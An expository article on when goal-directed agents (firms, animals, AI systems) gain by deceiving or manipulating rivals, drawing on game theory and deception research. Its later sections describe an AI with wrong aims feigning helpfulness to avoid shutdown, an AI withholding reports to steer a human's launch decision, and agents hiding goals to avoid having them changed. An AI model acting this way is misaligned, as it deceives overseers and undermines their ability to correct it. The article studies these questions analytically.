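# Machiavellian strategy among goal-directed agents: when rivalry produces deception and manipulation

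## Agents, rivals and private information

An agent uses a Machiavellian strategy when it pursues its goal by giving its rivals false beliefs or covertly steering their choices. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state, an animal or a computer program. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of the evidence comes from economics, evolutionary biology and multi-agent learning, in which several programs learn while interacting. The main question is when such a strategy works better than acting openly.

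In a simple example, a buyer wants a batch of precision valves in six weeks, and two suppliers bid for the contract. Each supplier knows whether it can meet the deadline, but the buyer sees only the bids, and writing "we can deliver in six weeks" costs a supplier nothing. The buyer pays in advance, so the winner makes a profit of $10,000 whether or not it delivers, and the loser makes nothing. The buyer gains $30,000 if the winner delivers and loses $30,000 if it doesn't. The buyer can also make the valves in its own workshop and break even.

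All three firms are agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an agent as an entity with preferences. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called the agent's payoff, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Sometimes only the order of the numbers matters, but when an agent has to weigh risks, as the buyer does, their sizes matter too. Many theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable. Under that definition, a bee or a country can have a goal without anything like a human mind.

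A strategy is a plan for what to do in every situation the agent might face. A supplier's strategy covers what it writes if it can deliver and what it writes if it cannot, and the buyer's covers whom to hire after every possible pair of bids. A belief is the probability an agent gives to something it cannot see, such as a supplier's true capacity. That capacity is the supplier's private information because it is relevant to the buyer's choice but the buyer cannot observe it. Chess has no private information of this kind because both players see the whole board. Econlib's biography of the economist John Harsanyi describes how he brought private information into the theory. John Nash had studied games in which every player knew the others' preferences. Harsanyi instead treated each player as one of several "types" and let the others assign a probability to each type. The valve buyer faces two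 types of supplier, those able to deliver and those unable to.

The suppliers are also rivals, because the success of one reduces the success of the other. Each therefore has to consider what the other expects, which is unnecessary when acting on an object. To kick a rock down a hill, a person needs to know only physical facts, such as the rock's mass and the slope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an attempt to kick a person down the hill will probably fail unless the victim learns of the plan too late to dodge.

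### What "fixed" means

A fixed goal is an objective that an agent does not revise during the interaction, whatever its rivals say or do. Suppose two suppliers are competing for a contract, and one wants the other to withdraw. It can't persuade its rival to stop wanting the profit, so it has to change the rival's beliefs or options. It might let slip that the buyer is close to bankruptcy, so that the contract looks worthless. The rumour works equally well whether it is true or false, provided the rival believes it. Or the supplier might limit its rival's options by signing an exclusive deal with the only foundry that casts the valve bodies.

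According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cortez landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships where the Aztecs could see. This left his own soldiers unable to retreat, and it also made him look confident. Whether or not he had good grounds for that confidence, the Aztecs reasoned that he must, and they withdrew into the hills.

Only the goal is fixed, so an agent may change its strategy every time it learns something. The goal does not have to be selfish. A charity bidding for a grant can have a fixed goal and rivals. Assuming fixed goals is a simplification, because people sometimes change what they want during a negotiation. The assumption suits a firm in a single tender better than it suits two friends settling a quarrel.

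### How a claim changes a belief

If a rival can work on an agent's beliefs, it matters how the agent forms them. The standard answer is Bayes' rule, whose core ideas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces to a paper by Thomas Bayes of 1763. For the valve buyer the rule reads:

P(able | claim) = P(claim | able) × P(able) / P(claim)

The left side is the probability that a supplier is able, given that it has claimed to be. Suppose that 40 suppliers in every 100 are able, and that 90% of them make the claim, since a few are cautious, along with 30% of the unable ones. Then 36 able suppliers and 18 unable ones claim they can deliver, so the chance that a claimant is able is 36/54, or two thirds. The remaining 4 able suppliers and 42 unable ones stay silent, so the chance that a silent bidder is able falls from 40% to about 9%.

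The claim reverses the buyer's decision. Before reading any bid, the buyer expects a hire to bring 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 30 = −6, so its own workshop is the better choice. After reading the claim, it expects 2/3 × 30 − 1/3 × 30 = +10, so it hires.

An unable supplier that has kept quiet now has a reason to make the claim, because the claim is free and a win brings 10. As more unable suppliers make it, the claim becomes weaker evidence of ability. Once over 60% of them do so, a claimant is more likely to be unable than able, and hiring no longer pays. If 90% of them do so, the same share as among able suppliers, 36 able and 54 unable firms make the claim. The buyer's belief that a claimant is able then returns to its starting point of 40%, so the buyer ignores the bids and makes the valves itself.

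That last situation is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. A supplier gains nothing by writing a different bid, because the buyer ignores bids. The buyer gains nothing by starting to trust them, because it can no longer use them to tell able suppliers from unable ones. The earlier situation, in which the buyer trusted claims and most unable suppliers kept quiet, was not an equilibrium. Once the buyer stops trusting claims, able suppliers lose contracts they would have fulfilled, and the buyer loses the benefit of hiring them. This result depends on the assumptions that the buyer cannot check a claim, failure carries no penalty, and the parties never meet again.

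### Three classes of game

How much an agent can gain by misleading another depends on how far their interests conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) credits the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work with dividing interactions into three classes. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

In a **zero-sum game**, one side's gain equals the other's loss. In matching pennies, which is about the simplest example, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ.

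| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If Row shows heads 70% of the time and Column notices, Column plays tails every time and wins an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, half and half. A player loses money by being predictable and can gain it by leading the rival to predict wrongly. The contest between the two suppliers belongs to this class as long as the buyer will hire one of them, because the profit of 10 then goes to one firm or the other. Subtracting 5 from each firm's payoff makes the payoffs sum to zero without changing either firm's incentives.

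In a **common-interest game**, all agents receive the same payoff from every outcome. The usual example is called Hi-lo:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both Up–Left and Down–Right are equilibria, since a player who alone switches away from either one gets 0. The players' problem is to coordinate on the better one. Neither can profit at the other's expense, because no cell of the table gives one player more than the other. Some writers define this class of games more loosely. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda on cooperation among machines and people, requires only that whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others'.

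A **mixed-motive game** is one in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that play games, gives a formal version. Write R_i(s, a) for the reward of agent i when the agents take the joint action a in state s. Rewards are identical for all agents, in every state and for every action, in a common-interest game. A game is mixed-motive if in at least one case two agents' rewards differ and the rewards of all the agents do not sum to zero. (Taken to the letter, this would also admit the suppliers' contest, where the payoffs sum to 10, so it helps to shift payoffs to a common zero first.)

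The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects, with the payoffs that the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff of 5 is called the temptation to defect, 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, 1 the punishment for mutual defection and 0 the sucker's payoff. Defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and two players who each follow their own interest get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs in the order temptation > reward > punishment > sucker's payoff produce the same dilemma.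 Often the reward must also be at least the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff. Here that average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners. The players did not defect in every round. Nash replied in written comments that this proved little about a single round, since a long series allows strategies that one round does not.

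Talking beforehand does not resolve the prisoners' dilemma, because nothing enforces a promise to stay silent. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for such messages, which do not reduce the sender's payoff, bind no one and cannot be verified. A player who sees from the table that defection is better in both columns will defect whatever it expects of the other, so in a single round a lie about one's own intentions cannot change its choice. A false promise helps only against a rival that would cooperate if it expected cooperation in return, in which case it raises the liar's payoff from 1 to 5.

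In other mixed-motive games, a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the stag hunt, in which two hunters who pursue a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who pursues hare gets 3 regardless, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the chance that the other will join is above three quarters. Doubt alone can prevent them from cooperating, even though neither would gain by misleading the other.

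Mixed motives are by far the most common case. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites a catalogue of games with two players and two moves each. There are 144 such games when they are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, conflict is almost never pure, because two of the three can usually gain by combining against the other. In the valve contract, for example, the suppliers are pure rivals for the profit when considered alone, but once the buyer is included, they could agree to raise both bids. An able supplier and the buyer also both gain if the buyer learns the truth.

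Research has not followed these proportions. The same work sorted papers by keyword, which it calls a rough proxy, and found that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers gave around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to studies of conflicting interest, compared with 2% for economics. This may be because two-player zero-sum games are easier to solve. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents in mixed-motive settings such as supply chains and joint ventures, describes these settings as less systematically covered than the other two classes. Much of what is known about machine bluffing therefore comes from games like poker, where players have no interests in common, and may not carry over to contracts between parties who share some interests.

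### The word "Machiavellian"

The word "Machiavellian" comes from the Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli, and above all from chapter 18 of *The Prince* (1916 edition), *Concerning the Way in Which Princes Should Keep Faith*. Machiavelli wrote there that a ruler must be a fox to discover snares and a lion to terrify wolves. The ruler need not keep a promise once keeping it would harm him and the reasons for making it have gone. He must also hide this side of himself and be "a great pretender and dissembler". The editor Burd thought that this chapter had given more offence than anything else in Machiavelli's writings. Machiavelli based his case for breaking faith on how other people will behave, and allowed that the precept would not hold if men were entirely good. He also wrote that a prince should not depart from the good when he can avoid it.

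Psychologists use "Machiavellianism" to mean how far a person endorses manipulating others. *Studies in Machiavellianism*, published by Richard Christie and Florence Geis in 1970, included a questionnaire that measures this with 20 statements, some written in Machiavelli's style. High scorers lied and bluffed more in Christie and Geis's experimental games, and stayed calmer while doing it. In the 1980s, primatologists used the term "Machiavellian intelligence" for the hypothesis that life in complicated social groups drove the evolution of intelligence. The term covers alliances and reconciliation as well as deceit.

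When applied to goal-directed agents, "Machiavellian" describes a strategy rather than a character trait. A supplier that claims it can deliver when it can't is using the same strategy whether it is run by a ruthless person, a frightened person or software. Someone who scores very high on Christie and Geis's scale of Machiavellianism may still bid honestly for years because honest bids win.

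## What deception and manipulation are

To deceive another agent is to intentionally cause it to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. A supplier deceives the buyer in this sense if it wins the valve contract by claiming it can deliver when it knows it cannot. The definition comes from the philosophy of human deception, which can assume that people have beliefs and intentions. It is less clear that firms and programs do, so applying the definition to them requires a way to infer an agent's beliefs and intentions from its behavior.

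### Belief and intention as tests of behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) offers such tests. A structural causal game consists of a diagram of a game and the probabilities of everything the agents do not choose. Arrows in the diagram show what affects what and what each agent can observe. One can change a single feature of the model, for example by letting an agent see a hidden fact, and work out what the agent would then do.

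An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would had it observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. By this test, a buyer that hires a supplier after reading its bid believes the supplier is able, because it would also hire a supplier it could see was able and turn away one it could see was not. The test does not depend on how confident the agent is. The buyer in the earlier example put the chance that the supplier was able at only two thirds, but it made the same decision as a buyer who was certain.

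An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting. To check this, suppose the effect was going to happen anyway. If the agent would then have acted differently, it intended the effect. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a slightly looser test, which requires only that the agent would not have minded acting differently. This suits claims that are free to make, because a supplier already certain of the contract would neither gain nor lose by dropping its claim.

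An agent S deceives another agent T about a claim when S intends to bring about T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it.

Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only its commander knows which. The commander defends or retreats, then the enemy sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The enemy gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The commander gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when the army is strong or retreating when it is weak. In one equilibrium, the commander always defends and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats.

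Suppose the army is weak. The enemy holds back, as it would if it knew the army was strong, but it would attack if it knew the truth. It therefore falsely believes that the army is strong. The commander defends and gets 2. If the enemy were never going to attack, the commander would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. The commander does not act on the claim that the army is strong, since it defends whether the army is strong or weak. All the conditions hold, so the commander has deceived the enemy.

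Honest errors do not count as deception. If one submarine sends another the true location of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the sender meant to influence the other's course but not to mislead it. A tennis umpire who mistakenly sees an out ball as in, and calls it in, causes a false belief but also holds that belief.

The tests oddly imply that a commander who can see that the army is weak, but defends regardless, has no belief about the army's strength, because none of the commander's behaviour depends on it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends, and that measuring belief by degrees is more precise than treating it as all-or-nothing.

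### Functional deception

Low-ranking male Kitui monkeys sometimes give a leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join their group. The other monkeys flee into the trees, and the newcomer stays out of the group. Krstić (2023) discusses this case in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, alongside simpler ones such as a snake that plays dead. The snake probably doesn't intend anyone to believe anything, so functional deception requires only a signal that misleads its receiver to the sender's benefit.

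The requirement that the sender benefit excludes accidents, as intention does in the philosophical definition. If misleading signals benefit the sender, natural selection or learning will maintain them. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard gives the same alarm as a monkey that is deceiving others, but the benefit of misleading others doesn't explain its call.

"Misleads" is harder to define. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in 2010 that a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. Fallis and Lewis (2019) show in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that this definition is too broad. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. The probability for each of the other two rises from one third to one half. One of them is empty, so the probability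 of a false state has risen even though you know more than before. Fallis and Lewis instead define a misleading signal as one that makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

With two possible states, Bayes' rule implies that a signal misleads exactly when senders use it less often in the true state than on average. In the valve example, 30% of unable suppliers at first made the claim, compared with 54% of all suppliers, so when an unable supplier made it, the buyer's probability that the supplier was unable fell from 60% to 33%. Once both types make the claim equally often, it no longer misleads anyone.

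Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the trick was new, the flash made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. Once the trick is established, the flash raises the probability of both in the same proportion. The male can correctly infer from it that one or the other is there, so Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward result that, on their analysis, the flash no longer deceives him. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they propose a different account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead and deceive him.

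The two definitions disagree about the war game in the same way. Because the commander always defends, the enemy still assigns a probability of 0.9 to the army being strong after seeing it defend. The commander deceives the enemy on Ward and colleagues' definition but not on Fallis and Lewis's. The enemy is no worse informed than it was before the commander acted, but it is worse informed than it would be if the commander were honest, and the definitions differ over which comparison matters. According to Fallis and Lewis, most philosophers would say that merely preventing someone from becoming better informed is keeping them in the dark rather than deceiving them.

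### Applying the definitions to machines

An advantage of the causal definition is that a program can check it. Sahbane and colleagues trained a simple agent on the war game and a betting game. In the betting game, the agent knows which of three equally likely numbers is correct and reports one to a bettor. In nine out of ten rounds, the agent gains when the bettor wins, but in the other it gains more from one particular wrong bet. Without intervention, the agent learned to deceive in both games. Its false report in the betting game also meets Fallis and Lewis's standard, because it lowers the bettor's probability for the correct number from one third to one tenth.

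Sahbane and colleagues then had a program check each policy in every possible situation and reject any that was deceptive, and the agent learned the best honest policy. They also tried removing the agent's influence over the other player during training. That worked in the war game, but in the betting game the agent learned nothing, because an honest report also influences the bettor. The games were tiny, with known rules and a fixed policy for the other player. Checking every situation would soon become impractical in anything larger, and nobody has a complete causal diagram of a negotiation between two language models.

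A functional definition of deception is based on which signals a system sends, what its receivers do and who gains. It can be applied without settling whether the system has intentions, and it covers systems too simple to plan. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) takes this approach, defining an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Roughly, an agent has this incentive if it gains by influencing another agent's choice, could not do so if the other agent saw the relevant fact, and gets a different choice from the one the other agent would make on seeing that fact.

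Their main example is an AI system with a 50% chance of sharing its human overseer's aims. It gains 10 points for staying switched on, loses 10 if the human shuts it down, and gains 1 for acting on its own aims or loses 1 for acting against them. A system with the wrong aims gets 9 points if it helps and stays on, but −9 if it openly pursues its aims and is shut down. It therefore helps, and the human leaves it running. The definition also covers deception by omission, deception as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, and denying someone information that the system itself lacks. Ward and colleagues think this breadth may be useful where safety is critical. Their 2023 definition is narrower because it counts only intended effects.

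A broad definition risks treating ordinary errors as deception. For example, language models often invent references, and an invented reference may please a user. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey that adopts a functional definition, counts a false output as deceptive only if it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver does. These conditions are a sensible way to separate a habit from an accident. But the survey's formal definition also requires the receiver's belief to differ from the system's own, so it does not entirely avoid the problem of deciding what a machine believes.

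"Benefit" also needs a careful definition. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a sender that misleads gets 4, more than the 0 it would get if the receiver knew the truth. But a signal carrying no information would bring it 12, and selection would make the misleading signal rarer over time. They conclude that the misleading signal might be a mere accident even though it beats telling the truth. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects to functional theories, Skyrms's in particular, because they classify some perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive. For a trained system, one would therefore want evidence that training strengthened the behaviour because it misled people, not just that a false statement happened to bring a reward.

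### The four marks of manipulation

Manipulation is covertly steering another agent's choices by exploiting how it forms beliefs, decides or learns. It does not require a false belief. For example, a firm may be able to choose its prices for what they will teach a rival's pricing software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat deception as a special case of manipulation and describe the wider notion by four marks:

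- Incentive: influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training. In a causal diagram, a path runs from the system's action through the person's beliefs or behaviour to the reward.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
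- Harm: on one account, the person is worse off overall than if the system had not acted.

A video service that earns money from viewing time has an incentive to make its users more predictable, but may never act on it. A system that behaves at random could, very rarely, do something manipulative without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues add intent as a criterion partly to exclude such flukes, though they admit that nobody agrees on how to measure it. Harm is contested too. Changing the default answer on an organ-donor form greatly affects how many people register, because many keep the default. One might call such a change beneficial manipulation, or object that bypassing people's judgement is itself a harm.

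Between rivals, incentive and harm are weak signs of manipulation. An agent nearly always has an incentive to influence a rival whose choices affect it, and in a zero-sum game whatever it gains, the rival loses. Intent and covertness are the main features that distinguish manipulation from ordinary competition.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. According to Carroll and colleagues, Susser and co-authors define it as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and regard covertness as its main difference from persuasion and coercion. Hidden influence undermines autonomy because people cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it. However, Noggle's review of the philosophical literature lists three common accounts, which describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. Pressure can be open, as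 when someone sulks until a friend gives in.

Carroll and colleagues lean towards the view that manipulation must be covert. On their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The sulking friend fits neither description well, because the other person has not really agreed to the pressure but still has more than one acceptable option. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position. It describes the hidden-influence view as the most influential in the field, but treats covertness as only an imperfect proxy for manipulation.

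Manipulation is hard to define partly because several things can be hidden. A car buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell a car but may not notice the techniques he uses. Carroll and colleagues focus on whether the person understands how the influence works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, also requires the system's objective to be hidden. The salesman would count as a manipulator only under the first, wider view. That view makes more sense for rivals, since each usually knows that the other wants to win.

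### Lying, secrecy, persuasion, threats and bribes

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone to accept. Lying and deceiving often go together, but neither requires the other. A supplier that says it can deliver when it believes it cannot is lying, even if the buyer ignores the bid and so is not deceived. A supplier can also deceive without lying, by arranging for the buyer to visit on the one day its workshop is busy.

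Secrecy leaves the other agent ignorant without giving it a false belief. A supplier that declines to discuss its capacity is being secretive. Its silence can become deceptive if the buyer expects a supplier in trouble to say so, because the buyer may then take the silence to mean that there is no trouble.

Persuasion changes a belief openly. The supplier might hand over its production records and invite the buyer to check them. Persuasion does not always rely on evidence. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic images of the effects of smoking, which may tell a smoker nothing new but do not seem clearly manipulative.

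A threat changes what will happen if the other agent refuses. If the supplier says it will cut off spare parts unless the buyer signs, the buyer understands the situation and chooses accordingly. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable option, and note that the victim is still able to make decisions. A threat the supplier could not carry out would also be deceptive.

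A bribe adds a reward for agreeing. A purchasing manager who takes $2,000 to choose a supplier knows what the money is for, so the supplier has not manipulated the manager. If the manager then tells the firm that the supplier submitted the best bid, the two of them have deceived the firm. Whether an act is deceptive therefore depends on whose beliefs one considers.

### Five hard cases

None of the following cases involves a lie, but the definitions disagree about most of them. The causal column follows Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition, the functional column follows Fallis and Lewis's 2019 analysis, and the last column applies Carroll and colleagues' four marks.

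| Case | Causal deception? | Functional deception? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker bet on a weak hand | Yes, if the opponent folds because of it | Yes, if weak hands bet less often than strong ones | Disputed, because the players agreed to a game with bluffing |
| Penalty kicker who randomises | No | No | No |
| True statement meant to mislead | Yes, if the target acts on the false conclusion | Yes, if the speaker gains | Yes |
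| Camouflage | No | Only while some prey remain easy to spot | No |
| Sincere promise, later broken | No | Only if such promises regularly pay | No |

Suppose a poker player is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, always bets with a strong one and bets a third of the time with a weak one. A bet then raises the opponent's probability of a strong hand from 50% to 75%. If the hand is weak, the bet has misled the opponent, even one who knows exactly how often the player bluffs. *Photuris* differs because the mimic's flash doesn't change the odds between predator and mate. If the opponent folds but would have called had they seen the cards, the bluff also meets the causal conditions. If they call, the player has only attempted to deceive them. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, quotes an executive who wondered whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it, but an opponent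 can know that bluffs occur without recognising one. It is unclear whether a bluff manipulates anyone, because poker players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing, and Carroll and colleagues regard influence that someone knowingly accepts as persuasion.

A penalty kicker who picks a side at random, and gives no sign of which, is only being secretive. Under the causal test, a goalkeeper who dives left believes the ball will go left, even though they are guessing, because they dive as they would if they knew it. The kick is still not deceptive, because the goalkeeper cannot see which side the kicker has chosen, so the choice does not influence the dive. A kicker who looks left and shoots right is sending a signal, and may be deceiving the goalkeeper.

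A supplier that has never had an order might truthfully write that it has never missed a deadline. Both definitions of deception apply to the claim the buyer is meant to infer, that the supplier is reliable. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. The fear may change your mind even if you form no false belief about the risk.

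Camouflage fails the causal test because a stick insect does not choose to look like a twig. Under a functional test, the answer can depend on how common the camouflage is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 twig-sized objects are insects. If half the insects look like twigs, a bird that sees a twig-like object should lower its probability of an insect from 1% to about 0.5%, so it is misled. If all the insects look like twigs, the probability stays at 1%, and the bird is uninformed but not misled. Krstić avoids this dependence by asking whether misleading is the trait's function, meaning the effect that helped the trait to spread. By that standard, camouflage is deceptive however common it becomes. The standard also covers people who do not realise why their behaviour works. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to enlarge their pupils because it made them look attractive; according to Krstić,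 it did so by falsely suggesting sexual arousal.

A supplier may promise delivery in good faith and later drop the job for a better one. It did not deceive the buyer when it made the promise, but if it changes its mind in March and lets the buyer keep waiting until May, its silence may be deceptive. Machiavelli's advice to break promises once the reasons for them have gone is therefore not advice to deceive, though his advice to hide the habit is. Functional deception does not depend on whether the promise was sincere. If a fire prevented delivery, the false impression was an accident, but a supplier that regularly abandons sincere promises and profits from its customers' trust meets the functional conditions. The difference matters for software agents, which may make a promise and later betray it without any plan connecting the two, so broken truces between AI agents are hard to classify.

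## The argument from a fixed goal to deception

Suppose a supplier that cannot make valves in six weeks wants the contract and cares about nothing else. A short argument leads from that goal to a lie:

1. The agent takes whatever action best serves its goal.
2. A rival's action affects that goal.
3. The rival acts on its beliefs.
4. The agent can change those beliefs.
5. Some false belief would make the rival act more favourably.
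6. The gain from causing that belief exceeds the expected cost.

Conclusion: the agent deceives its rival.

The rival here is the buyer, which does better by turning the supplier away.

The conclusion follows only if the premises are made stronger. The agent must be able to produce the particular false belief that would help it, and a buyer may not believe a supplier with an obvious reason to lie. The agent must also notice the opportunity. *AI Deception* groups the abilities needed under perception, planning and performance, since a system has to understand its situation, work out a strategy and carry it out. Finally, deception must gain the agent more than its best honest action would, so a supplier that could win just as easily with the truth has no reason to lie.

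With these additions the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The most doubtful premises are that the agent does whatever best serves its goal and that the lie helps that goal more than it harms it.

### What a lie costs

In the earlier example, the supplier faced no penalty for a false claim. Suppose instead that the buyer can penalize any lie it discovers. The contract is still worth $10,000. A truthful bid offering delivery in ten weeks has a 0.2 chance of winning, and a false bid promising six weeks has a 0.6 chance. The buyer has a 0.3 chance of discovering the lie, whether or not the bid wins.

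The truthful bid brings an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2. With a penalty of 5, the false bid brings 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5, so the supplier lies. With a penalty of 15, it brings 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, and honesty wins. In general, lying pays when

(extra chance of winning) × (value of contract) > (chance of exposure) × (penalty)

The left side is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so honesty becomes the better policy once the penalty passes about 13.3. Other changes can also reverse the decision:

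| Situation | False bid | Truthful bid |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Penalty of 15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Penalty of 15, contract worth 20 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Penalty of 15, but the firm has only 8 to lose | 3.6 | 2 |
| Penalty of 5, truthful bid wins half the time | 4.5 | 5 |

A penalty that prevents lies about small contracts may therefore fail with large ones, or with firms too poor to pay it. A supplier whose honest bid is already competitive has the least reason to lie. Suppliers also have to rely on their own estimates. With a penalty of 15, lying breaks even when the chance of exposure is about 27%, so a supplier that guesses 25% when the true figure is 30% will lie and, on average, end up worse off. The table also omits repeat business and the possibility that others can tell in advance what kind of agent they are dealing with, both of which can make lying less profitable.

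*AI Deception* makes the much stronger claim that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors when triggered by external conditions". The bidding case supports this only if "incentive" means the gain from deception minus its costs. A supplier facing a penalty of 15 can lie and would gain from being believed, but still does better by telling the truth.

Whether a false belief would help depends partly on what the rival already believes. Ward and colleagues describe a nuclear command system in which an AI trained to prevent launches can pass an intelligence report to a human or withhold it. The AI doesn't know whether the report predicts an attack. The human wants to launch if an attack is coming and not otherwise. If the human starts 70% sure of an attack, they will launch unless they see the report, so the AI passes it on and gains a 30% chance of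 preventing the launch. If the human starts only 30% sure, they will not launch without the report, so the AI, with the same goal, withholds it. Withholding a report one hasn't read is closer to secrecy than to deception, although Ward and colleagues' broad 2022 definition of deception covers it.

### Goals and rules of conduct

An agent may have a fixed goal and also follow a rule against lying. A supplier with such a rule never considers the false bid, so it bids truthfully. When the penalty is 5, it gets an average of 2, although the false bid would have given it an average of 4.5.

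Suppose the supplier's goal also includes honesty, so that it counts each lie as a loss of 3, on top of any penalty. The false bid is then worth only 1.5 to it, less than the truthful one, so it tells the truth. If the contract were worth 20, however, the false bid would bring 12 − 1.5 − 3 = 7.5 against 4 for the truthful one, and the supplier would lie. A fixed loss per lie prevents only those lies that gain less than that loss. An agent that wants as few lies as possible in the world might also tell one lie to prevent two, which a rule against lying would forbid.

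A rule against false statements would leave a gap, because the supplier could still truthfully write that it has never missed a deadline if it has never had an order. The fixed goal gives the supplier a reason to look for such gaps, so a rule must cover deception, not just lying, to block the argument.

One could defend the first premise by treating the rule against lying as part of the agent's goal. If we infer the goal entirely from what the agent does, a supplier that never lies has a goal that lying does not serve. The premise is then true almost by definition. But lying would now set back the supplier's goal more than it advances it, so the argument still does not show that the supplier will lie.

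In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people are like this, and an argument that assumes a single overriding goal will overpredict how often they deceive.

How far this applies is less clear when an agent's values are unknown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. The same could be true of lying. But a buyer usually knows something about its suppliers, and a developer knows something about how it trained a system.

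### Whether the goal has to be fixed

The six premises do not include a fixed goal. One supplier might never stop wanting this contract, while a good argument could persuade another to care more about the buyer's success. Until someone persuades the second supplier, both face the same choice between 4.5 and 2. The goal an agent has when it bids leads it to lie.

A fixed goal does not rule out a settlement either. If a competitor offered the supplier a subcontract worth 5 to withdraw, the supplier would do better to accept than to lie, and its goal would stay the same. If the supplier's goal is open, the buyer can try to change it as well as check the supplier's claims.

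An agent whose goal can be changed may have another reason to deceive. If others could change its goal, and the change would make its present goal less likely to be achieved, the agent has a reason to hide that goal from them. An agent whose goal nobody can change does not need to hide it for this reason.

This reasoning assumes that a rational agent tries to keep its goals, but philosophers dispute this assumption. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent that can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. If the agent cares only about the prizes, keeping its desires is never worse, and is better if it now prefers the second prize. If it may also care whether its desires change, there are three possible results: it keeps its desires and gets the first prize, keeps them and gets the second,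 or changes them and gets the first. If each result is equally likely to be the one it likes best, the agent has a two in three chance of keeping its desires.

Gallow also gives an exception, in which an agent wants to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing left makes it want to press right instead, and pressing right makes it want to press left again. The agent should press left anyway, because it could keep its goal only by never pressing the left button.

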